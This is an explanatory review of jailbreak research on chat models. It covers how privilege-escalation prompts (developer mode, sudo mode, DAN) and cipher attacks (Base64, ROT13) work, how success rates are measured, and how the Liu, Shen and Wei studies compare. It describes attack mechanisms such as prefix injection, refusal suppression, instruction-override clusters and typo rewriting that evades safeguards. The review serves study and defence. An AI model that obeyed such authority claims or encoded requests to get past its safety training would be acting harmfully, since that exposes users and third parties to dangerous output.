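# Jailbreaks by claimed authority and by cipher: how they work, how they are classified and how often they succeed

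## Safety training, jailbreaks and how success is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. Users began looking for ways around these refusals almost as soon as the chatbots appeared, and two techniques recur. A privilege-escalation attack relies on a claim that the user, the prompt or the model's current mode has the authority to lift restrictions, for example through a developer mode or an administrator's permission. A cipher attack puts the request, the answer or both into a cipher or encoding, so that the telltale words never appear in plain text.

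### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. None of the text is marked as off limits at this stage. The model learns grammar, chemistry, the tone of official notices and unusual notations from web pages and code. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* that the text inevitably includes harmful material, and they give this as the reason developers add safety training before release.

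A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations in which an instruction receives a helpful reply.

Safety training is usually described as the last stage of training, but developers often mix it with the previous stage. One method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

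Neither method reliably removes what a model learned in pretraining. Yi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a research team fine-tuned safety-trained models on as few as 340 examples of prohibited answers. The models then produced harmful output 95% of the time. So few examples are unlikely to have taught them the subject matter. The models probably had the knowledge already, and the extra training weakened their tendency to refuse. Jailbreaks target the same tendency through the prompt alone. They either set the model's training to follow instructions and continue text against its training to refuse (competing objectives) or use a kind of input that safety training does not cover (mismatched generalization).

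Many companies therefore add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens for harmful content. In *SoK*, a survey of such "guardrails", Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain that a classifier can check the prompt before it reaches the model or the response before it reaches the user. If the classifier flags the content, the user gets a stock refusal. An attack on such a system has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training. The classifier will also block some harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues count this false positive rate as part of any fair assessment.

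### One stream of text

A model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, although a chat application displays it as separate speech bubbles. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the harmony format describes this sequence for its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a reserved marker and the name of a role. A second marker separates the role from the content, and a third ends the message. In the guide's simplest example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is, the string stops just after the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

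The format has five roles. System messages carry settings such as the current date, developer messages carry instructions from whoever built the application, and tool messages carry results from tools such as web search. The user and the assistant are the two parties to the chat. Most people call the developer's instructions the "system prompt", whichever role they are labelled with. When instructions conflict, the model should rank them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Model developers instil such a ranking, known as an instruction hierarchy, through training, so it is a learned tendency, like refusal.

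*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly labels determine which role a model treats text as belonging to. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the role that each of several models assigned to a token. To keep the probes from learning style, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five labels. They then ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening. The passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. Wording outweighed the labels in this one conversation on one model, and user-style text under a tool label gave the same pattern on other models.

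### Where the operating-system analogy fails

In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Naik and colleagues (2023) trace the word "jailbreak", as applied to language models, to privilege escalation in operating systems. Every program runs under an account, and when it tries to open a protected file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks what that account may do. Privilege escalation means getting rights that the account does not have, typically by exploiting a bug, so that an ordinary user ends up with the powers of an administrator, or "root".

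Claiming authority in a prompt resembles privilege escalation in that someone of low standing gets treatment reserved for someone of higher standing, but the mechanism is different. A chat model has no account whose rights a sentence can raise. When a user types that they are an administrator, the sentence joins the other tokens and shifts the probabilities of what comes next. The same claim can therefore work on one try and fail on the next, whereas a program that has gained root access keeps it until something takes it away. A successful jailbreak also doesn't unlock stored files, since the model can only produce what its weights already allowed.

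The application's software controls who can write the developer message and which tools the model can use, and nothing a user types can change those permissions. OpenAI uses the word "root" for the top level of authority in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the document itself was still the only source of root-level instructions. A user who claims root authority is therefore wrong by definition, but whether a trained model rejects the claim has to be tested.

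### Jailbreak and prompt injection

It helps to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. A jailbreak defeats a model's safety training, and the attacker is usually the person typing. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys them instead of its user or deployer. The user is often the victim. In 2023 Rao and colleagues still treated the two terms as one. In their example, a developer instructs a model to translate English into Spanish, and they count it as a jailbreak if a user's input asks for Hindi and the model complies. This doesn't defeat safety training, because developers don't train models to refuse Hindi.

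Jailbreaks and injections overlap. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, and note that chat jailbreaks are a broader group. A message that falsely claims to be the system prompt can therefore be both. A harmful request that a user types in Base64, without imitating such a role, is only a jailbreak.

### Encodings and ciphers

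An encoding is a public format for representing data. It has no key, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse it. A cipher transforms text by a rule or key that the reader must know or work out.

Base64 is an encoding that software uses to carry arbitrary data through channels built for text. It turns three bytes into four characters. The letters c, a and t are stored as the numbers 99, 97 and 116, which in binary make 24 digits:

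01100011 01100001 01110100

Base64 regroups the 24 bits of "cat" into four sets of six (011000 110110 000101 110100), which represent the numbers 24, 54, 5 and 52. A fixed table of 64 characters assigns Y, 2, F and 0 to those numbers, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0". A Caesar cipher instead moves each letter a set number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. With a key of three, c becomes f, a becomes d and t becomes w, so "cat" becomes "fdw".

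As secrecy, neither is worth much. Anyone can decode Base64 at once, and a Caesar cipher has only 25 shifts to try. The point of a cipher attack is to exploit a gap between what the model can read and what its safety training or a classifier recognises. Rao and colleagues already listed Base64 as a way past content filters, remarking that models can convert such text unaided. For a cipher with a freshly chosen key, the prompt has to supply the rule or the model has to infer it. (The term "cipher attack" covers encodings as well, except where the difference matters.)

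### Attack success rate

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge marks as having produced the forbidden response. The definition of an attempt varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is usually a share of goals, where each goal is one harmful request, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many tries succeeds.

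Suppose a researcher sends a model ten requests in some cipher, once each. Four replies are refusals. Two are gibberish. One agrees cheerfully and then offers nothing usable, and three give real help. Two of those three, however, answer requests that were never harmful, such as a request for tips on using a dating app. (The example is invented.)

| How the researcher counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
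| Any reply that is not a refusal | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Same, but gibberish is a failure | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Same, but gibberish drops out of the count | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Only replies that give real help | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Real help, after removing the two harmless requests | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Same, with ten tries per request | about 6 of 8 | about 74% |

Every row describes the same attack. The last row assumes that every try on every request has the same one-in-eight chance of success, independent of the other tries. If p is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which here is 1 − (7/8)^10.

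These problems occur in published work, including in the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts, including the dating-app question, that an earlier benchmark had presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine. The benchmark's creators had reported their highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category.

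The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%. A fine-tuned classifier gave it 62.7%, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, following the published StrongREJECT instructions, gave it 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the attacked models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Cipher attacks can be mis-scored in the same way, since a model can treat decoding the request as the whole task.

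StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero. Otherwise the judge rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2)/8. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success, so two ratings of 3, which give exactly 0.5, do not qualify. No single judge was always the strictest. The fine-tuned classifier gave zero to a science-fiction framing that Qwen3-30B scored at 37.3%. Researchers must also decide how to count partial answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counted replies that people had labelled "partially successful" as successes.

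Two studies estimated how often automated judges err by comparing their verdicts with human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 labelled answers. A purpose-trained classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of what it flagged was not harmful. Three general models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Those three were small and Gao did not tune their prompts, so their results don't show how well the best available judges perform. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found 89.0% overall agreement between its automated judging and human labels on 600 attempts, but the automated judges missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity.

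Such errors by the judge distort comparisons between models. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is a times the judge's hit rate plus (1 − a) times its false-alarm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge overcounts successes for one model and undercounts them for the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

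Extra tries inflate the measured success rate and give the judge more chances to be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) corrected success rates for the judge's false positives. In one case, the correction moved an attack that keeps resampling until a response passes from first place to last.

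### Why a baseline matters

Models sometimes comply with a harmful request that nobody has disguised, so a jailbreak's success rate means little without a baseline. The baseline is the success rate when the same requests are sent plainly to the same model, with the same judge and the same number of tries. Studies that report a baseline often allow it only one try but allow the attack dozens. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline more tries on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. They sent the 160 prompts unaltered, sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes output highly random, and measured a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original benchmark had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%, though the judges were not identical and the loose choice of prompts raises the baseline.

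Nguyen and colleagues got a similar effect with ordinary settings and more clearly harmful requests. On a single try, Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 requests. After 100 tries each, half of them had succeeded at least once by Qwen3-30B's scoring, and 42% by a rough reading by hand. Their single-try baseline also shows that an attack can do worse than no attack. On Vicuna, plain English requests succeeded 24% of the time by Qwen3-30B's scoring. The same requests translated into four languages succeeded 6% of the time, counting the best of the four answers.

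## The 2023 study of 78 ChatGPT prompts that named privilege escalation

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (May 2023), published six months after ChatGPT's release, Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 jailbreak prompts shared online, sorted them by technique and measured how often each technique worked. They called one group "privilege escalation". The success rates are out of date, since OpenAI has long since replaced the models they attacked. They are still worth checking because the study has been influential (its 2024 version has 171 citations) and seems to show that claiming authority works better than most other jailbreaks.

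The prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreak prompts. Each is a template with a gap for the request. The researchers wrote 40 questions to fill the gap, five for each of eight areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations, high-risk government decisions and "unlawful practices" such as unlicensed medical or legal advice. They sent every combination of prompt and question five times to each of the two models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost about $402.

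The researchers judged the answers by hand. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the version of the study published in July 2024, reports that they checked only whether ChatGPT gave a coherent response, not whether it was accurate or feasible. This standard is lenient, since a confident but useless answer counts as a success. The choice of prompts also favours high success rates, because people tend to share prompts that have worked for them.

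### Ten patterns in three types

Three of the researchers independently sorted the prompts, starting with eight categories from a guide by Learn Prompting, a website that teaches people to write prompts. They then met to settle disagreements, merged some categories, added others and sorted the prompts again. They ended up with ten patterns, and a prompt can have several.

They then grouped the patterns into three types by the intention behind them. "Pretending" prompts keep the forbidden question but change the setting, usually by giving ChatGPT a character to play. "Attention shifting" prompts turn the question into a different task, such as continuing a story or predicting a program's output. "Privilege escalation" prompts are meant to remove the restrictions before the question is asked. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes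 privilege escalation as making the model believe that it has superpowers or is in a "sudo" mode, but the study of the 78 prompts recorded only what the model wrote and did not test what it believed.

Privilege escalation covers three patterns:

- **Superior model.** The prompt invokes a more capable AI whose wishes are supposed to outrank ChatGPT's rules. In the example that Schulhoff describes in *Authorized User*, a page on the Learn Prompting site, the user poses as a more advanced model with the job of overseeing less advanced ones.
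- **Sudo mode.** On Unix-like operating systems, sudo is a command that lets approved users run programs with an administrator's rights. The prompt tells ChatGPT that it has an equivalent mode. One of Schulhoff's examples calls it "kernel mode" and describes how the model behaves in it. ChatGPT acknowledged the mode and then announced that it was alive and free. This is a performance of the description, and it gives no help with anything dangerous.
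- **Simulated jailbreaking.** Liu and colleagues define this only as a prompt that simulates the process of jailbreaking. Presumably the model acts out its own release from the rules and answers from there.

The boundaries between these patterns are loose. In the researchers' main example of privilege escalation, the user asks ChatGPT to simulate a developer mode in which OpenAI's content policies do not apply. In the 2024 version, the researchers classify this prompt as "superior model", although it mentions no other model and would fit "sudo mode" at least as well.

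### What the success rates rest on

Liu and colleagues reported that the simulated jailbreaking and superior model patterns were the most effective. The first three columns below come from their results. The last column leaves out political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, where every attempt succeeded.

| Pattern | Prompts | Published rate | Rate in the six restricted areas |
|---|---|---|---|
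| Simulated jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | 62 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

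ChatGPT answered the questions in those two areas with or without a jailbreak, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI had imposed no restrictions there. Some of these questions seem harmless. One asked for the most effective way to target young voters, and another asked how police can get information from suspects without violating their constitutional rights. Attempts in these two areas made up a quarter of the total and succeeded automatically. Excluding them lowers every success rate but doesn't change the ranking.

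The small number of prompts is a bigger problem. Each prompt produced 25 attempts per area, from five questions asked five times each. Sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking have 50 attempts per area, so each rests on only two prompts. Repeating those prompts hundreds of times shows how they perform, but a different pair could have given a very different rate. On one question about unlawful practices, the two sudo prompts averaged 2.5 successes in five rounds with a spread of 2.5, which means that one worked every time and the other never did. The superior-model result is better supported, with ten prompts and a success rate about eight percentage points higher than role play.

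### A wrong figure for GPT-4

The pattern table does not name a model, but its numbers of attempts fit only one of the two. That model must be GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the table lists 1,519 successes on adult content for role-play prompts alone, more than the 1,354 that all 78 prompts together had on GPT-4. The high rates for privilege escalation therefore apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model. The 2023 study gives no breakdown by pattern for GPT-4.

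Even on this reading, the tables do not fully agree. For unlawful practices, they list 1,546 successes on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,284 of them from role-play prompts. That leaves 262 successes for the other eight prompts, which were tried only 200 times. Someone may have mislabelled the rows, since swapping the GPT-3.5 totals for unlawful practices and harmful content would remove this particular conflict.

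The text of the study mistakenly gives GPT-4's overall success rate as 87.2%, which is evidently the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The area totals add up to 13,603 successes in 15,600 attempts (87.2%) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11,638 in 15,600 (74.6%) for GPT-4. Another table in the paper also gives 74.6% for GPT-4. In the six restricted areas, the rates are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.1% for GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues revised the preprint in March 2024 but kept the sentence. The July 2024 version omits it without comment and reports new experiments. It also introduces another error in its text, which lists 14 prompts for attention shifting and five for privilege escalation. Its diagram lists 14 for privilege escalation, which matches the sum of the ten, two and two prompts in the three patterns.

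The two unrestricted areas also distort the comparison with plain requests, this time by understating the effect of the jailbreaks. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the 40 questions five times each without a jailbreak, 58 of the 200 attempts (29.0%) succeeded, against 74.6% with jailbreaks. But 50 of those 58 successes came from the two areas that OpenAI did not restrict. In the other six, plain requests succeeded in 8 of 150 attempts (5.3%), against 66.1% for the jailbreak prompts as a whole.

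### Why the effect of the authority claim is unknown

Of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts, 13 also used pretending. The exception is the developer-mode prompt, and neither version of the study gives its success rate separately. The superior-model rate therefore mostly reflects prompts that combine a claim of authority with a character, a fictional setting or some other pretence.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the overlap. Pretending is easy because it only requires a change of setting, whereas a sudo prompt requires some knowledge of operating systems. Pretending also had a record of success, so people who tried other techniques tended to add it. Another reason may be that ChatGPT has no sudo mode, so a prompt that invokes one usually has to describe how the model behaves in that mode, and such a description is close to a role.

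The comparison with role play is hard to interpret. Role play appears in 70 of the 78 prompts, almost certainly including most of the privilege-escalation prompts, so the two groups overlap. The prompts also differ in length, wording and age. To isolate the effect of claiming authority, a researcher could send the same model the same questions with two versions of a role-play prompt that differ only in that claim, but the study contains no such pair.

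The researchers give two explanations for the success of superior model and simulated jailbreaking. The first, that both aim for the highest possible level of access, takes the operating-system analogy too literally. The second is that combining techniques makes a prompt more complex and therefore stronger. The study tests neither explanation, and its results for program execution are evidence against the second, since ChatGPT sometimes explained the program without getting to the forbidden question.

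### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known jailbreaks of the time were the "Do Anything Now", or DAN, prompts. In the early versions, the user tells ChatGPT to play a character named DAN who can do anything and need not follow OpenAI's rules. Some versions add a game in which the character loses points for refusing. These prompts count as pretending in Liu and colleagues' terms because nobody in them claims authority over the model, although later related prompts added such a claim.

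Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions of DAN with 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. Each total includes 50 successes in the unrestricted areas, so DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of the other 150 attempts, or 29%. The researchers believed that the older versions did worse because OpenAI had learned to block them. That may be right, but the newer prompts may instead have been better written, and a single round of testing cannot show which explanation is correct. The creation dates don't help, because the study lists the same date for versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6.

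*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how such prompts spread, using a much larger collection of 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. To find families among them, the researchers measured how many small edits were needed to turn one prompt into another, linked those that were similar enough and ran a clustering algorithm on the links. This produced 131 clusters, 11 of which had nine or more prompts.

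The cluster containing the original DAN prompt was the earliest and most widespread. Its first prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants had reached other Reddit forums and Discord a month later. The researchers saw no new copies after October 2023. A second cluster, first seen in February, combined an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that ChatGPT was in "developer mode", and a demand that it make up an answer if it had none. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the original DAN cluster, and they circulated for 280 days, longer than any other large cluster.

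Most jailbreaks didn't last nearly as long. The small clusters circulated for 42 days on average and were shared by two accounts, while the large ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work and drop the others. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. A few were more persistent, including one Discord user who refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

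Shen and colleagues also tested 55 prompts, five from each large cluster, on six models. They asked 390 questions in 13 areas, five times each. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for plain questions. The high baseline again comes from areas that the model barely restricted. On political lobbying, plain questions succeeded 96.7% of the time and jailbreaks 89.6%. On illegal activity, plain questions succeeded 5.3% of the time, the average jailbreak 51.7% and the best one every time. The best prompt in the developer-mode cluster succeeded about 99% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though that prompt too combined several techniques.

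The correlation between prompt length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues' idea that complexity makes prompts stronger, because length is only a rough measure of complexity.

The exact rates may be unreliable because Shen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply answered the question. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 330 replies that people had labelled, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. It recognised none of the genuine successes. They left out obvious refusals to make the task hard and counted only complete answers as successes, so their result doesn't show that the 2023 rates are wrong by a similar amount.

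### What later models did with these prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on two later versions of GPT-3.5:

| GPT-3.5 version | Plain questions | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, the average jailbreak worked much less often than asking the question directly. The model seems to have started refusing anything that came with a known jailbreak. It had not become stricter about the questions themselves, since the success rate for plain questions hardly changed. When the researchers attached some of the failed prompts to harmless questions such as 1 + 1, the model still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

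If so, the safeguard depended heavily on wording. When the researchers introduced typing errors into 10% of the words, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They allowed several rewrites of each prompt, so some of the increase comes from the extra tries. Three prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewriting.

In Liu and colleagues' second round of tests, reported in the 2024 version, two of the authority claims, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking, succeeded 48.5% and 50% of the time against the newer GPT-3.5. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the rates were 21% and 19%, among the lowest of the ten patterns. These averages include high-risk government decisions, where every attempt still succeeded. In the other seven areas, the rates were about 10% and 7%. Superior model succeeded more often and ranked fifth. Text continuation,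 one of the weakest patterns in the first round, was now the strongest, at about 40%.

Two of the authority patterns also had the largest drops in success rate between the March and June versions of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues measured the change with Cliff's delta, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the drop in the success rate. Averaged over the areas, it was 0.65 for sudo mode, 0.59 for simulated jailbreaking and 0.40 for role play. The researchers conclude that the models' safety systems can detect direct attempts to gain elevated access. OpenAI may equally have trained the models on these particular prompts, which had been public for months. With only two prompts per pattern, the results cannot show which explanation is right. A model that has learned to refuse one well-known sudo prompt may still accept a new one.

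The two studies differ on how quickly GPT-3.5 became harder to jailbreak. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the average jailbreak's success rate fell by little more than a percentage point between March and June 2023. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the overall success rate fell from 87.2% to 53.1%, supposedly between the same versions. The studies used different prompts, questions and judges, and the 2024 paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-3.5 it tested, so the timing is uncertain. Both studies found a clear decline by the end of their tests.

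Tests of other jailbreaks suggest that the decline continued, though unevenly. Huang and colleagues ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell with newer models. Some small models also resisted well, but only because they couldn't follow complicated instructions. In August 2026, testers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* searched for "universal" jailbreaks, those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. They assembled attacks from a pool of basic techniques, both at random and with expert guidance, and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are only indirect evidence about the 2023 prompts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also observe, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, that stronger safeguards push attackers towards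 increasingly complex jailbreaks.

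## The 2023 experiment that explained why both kinds of attack work

Liu and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT but could only guess why. Two months later, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The researchers designed attacks around each failure and tried them on three chat models. Competing objectives mainly explains why privilege-escalation attacks work, and mismatched generalization mainly explains why cipher attacks do. The researchers tested a developer-mode prompt and Base64 on the same models with the same requests, so the results for the two can be compared directly.

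### Competing objectives

On most prompts, a chat model's training to predict text and follow instructions doesn't conflict with its training to refuse. A jailbreak can create a conflict by making refusal a very unlikely reply based on the rest of the model's training.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with an attack they call prefix injection. The user asks a forbidden question and tells the model to begin its reply by agreeing enthusiastically. That instruction is harmless by itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Once it has agreed, the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer, because the model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, and people in pretraining text rarely agree enthusiastically and then refuse.

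Safety training makes P(refusal | question) high, but after the attack the probability of refusal is P(refusal | question, agreement), which can be far lower. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe a related hypothesis, that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If that is right, a model with safety training and one without it would finish a half-written answer in much the same way.

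Another attack, refusal suppression, gives the model style rules that exclude the stock phrases of a refusal, so a model that follows them is less likely to begin its reply with one. Once the reply has begun some other way, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Even a ban on long words can have this effect, because models usually refuse in fairly formal language.

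Wei and colleagues locate the root of the problem in the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this was roughly

R − βD + γL

R is the answer's score from the model that predicts people's preferences. D measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and L measures how well it still predicts pretraining text. The developer chooses the weights β and γ. The D and L terms reward the language model for staying close to its earlier behaviour, even while it learns to refuse.

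This shows that there is a trade-off, but not that safety must lose. A large enough reward for refusing would outweigh the other two terms on any prompt that training covers. The difficulty is with prompts that training doesn't cover, where the other failure occurs.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied, so a model learns abilities that its examples of refusal don't cover. If a prompt relies on one of those abilities, the model may understand and follow it even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

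Wei and colleagues use Base64 as their main case. They think large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining and that what they learn in instruction training carries over to it, so they follow encoded instructions directly. Safety training probably includes no text this unnatural. A model can read "Y2F0" much as it reads "cat", but a whole request in Base64 looks nothing like the requests it learned to refuse.

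Many other disguises could exploit the same gap. One is ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a key of 13, which turns "cat" into "png". Users can also write in Morse code or Pig Latin, swap letters for similar-looking symbols, split a sensitive word into pieces or translate the request into another language. Mismatched generalization also includes attacks that don't disguise the request, such as placing it among unrelated tasks or asking for the answer in an unusual format like JSON, a notation for structured data.

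### Why the match is imperfect

A privilege-escalation prompt typically describes an unrestricted mode and tells the model to answer in it, so the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The developer-mode prompts in the experiment also told the model to put a particular label before each unrestricted answer, which works like prefix injection. A long, oddly formatted description of an invented mode may also be unlike anything in safety training, in which case mismatched generalization contributes too.

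The Base64 attack also combines the two mechanisms. Its strongest version asks for the reply in Base64, and a model that follows this instruction can't begin with the usual words of a refusal. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this exploits the same property as prefix injection, since what the model has already written affects whether it refuses.

Peláez-González and colleagues distinguish these failures by the part of the training data an attack exploits. Competing objectives arise where an answer is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization arises in areas that pretraining covered but safety training did not. They add a third failure, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training included too few examples, so small changes to a prompt can bypass it.

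This scheme still classifies ciphers as mismatched generalization and "Do Anything Now" as competing objectives, but it classifies forced openings differently. If an attacker can write the start of the model's reply, Peláez-González and colleagues call it mismatched generalization in the output, whereas Wei and colleagues treat a requested opening as competing objectives. The 2025 analysis classifies the *Jailbroken* attacks as a whole as a mixture.

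It is a conceptual analysis with no new experiments, so it can't show which description of forced openings is better. But the added category fits one result that the other two explain poorly. Shen and colleagues got blocked jailbreaks to work again on GPT-3.5 by adding typing errors. Those errors create no new conflict between objectives, and reading them takes no special ability. The model's refusals didn't extend far beyond the original wording.

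### How the experiment worked

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, counting the plain request as one. They based most of the others on the two failures and took four from Jailbreak Chat, the website where Liu and colleagues got their prompts. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using the versions available in late April and early May 2023.

Half of the 32 curated requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The companies had therefore already marked these requests as harmful. The plain versions succeeded once with GPT-4, once with GPT-3.5 Turbo and never with Claude, a much cleaner baseline than Liu and colleagues had.

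The researchers used a further 317 requests, written by GPT-4, to check whether the attacks worked beyond the curated set. They removed duplicates and any request that GPT-4 or Claude answered without a jailbreak, and didn't look at the rest until they had collected the replies. They tried only the three best attacks on this set, and only with GPT-4 and Claude.

The researchers labelled about 5,500 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined the harmful part, and as a success if the reply was harmful and on topic. They labelled anything else unclear, including gibberish and answers to a misread question, such as a list of font websites in response to a ROT13 request about buying unlicensed guns. Like Liu and colleagues, they did not score accuracy.

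The researchers set the models to pick the most probable token every time, which largely removes chance from the replies. They also put a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", through every attack to check whether the models could still understand the question.

### Developer mode against Base64

The table gives the share of the 32 curated requests on which each attack succeeded. One request is worth about three percentage points.

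| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Developer mode | 53% | 0% | 78% |
| Developer mode, variant | 50% | 9% | 97% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 reply only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| ROT13 request | 16% | 3% | 6% |

Neither kind of attack was stronger overall. Developer mode did far better with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Base64 did far better with Claude. With GPT-4, developer mode worked on 17 of the 32 requests and Base64 on 11, a difference too small to show reliably which works better. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 36% to 69% for developer mode and from 20% to 52% for Base64.

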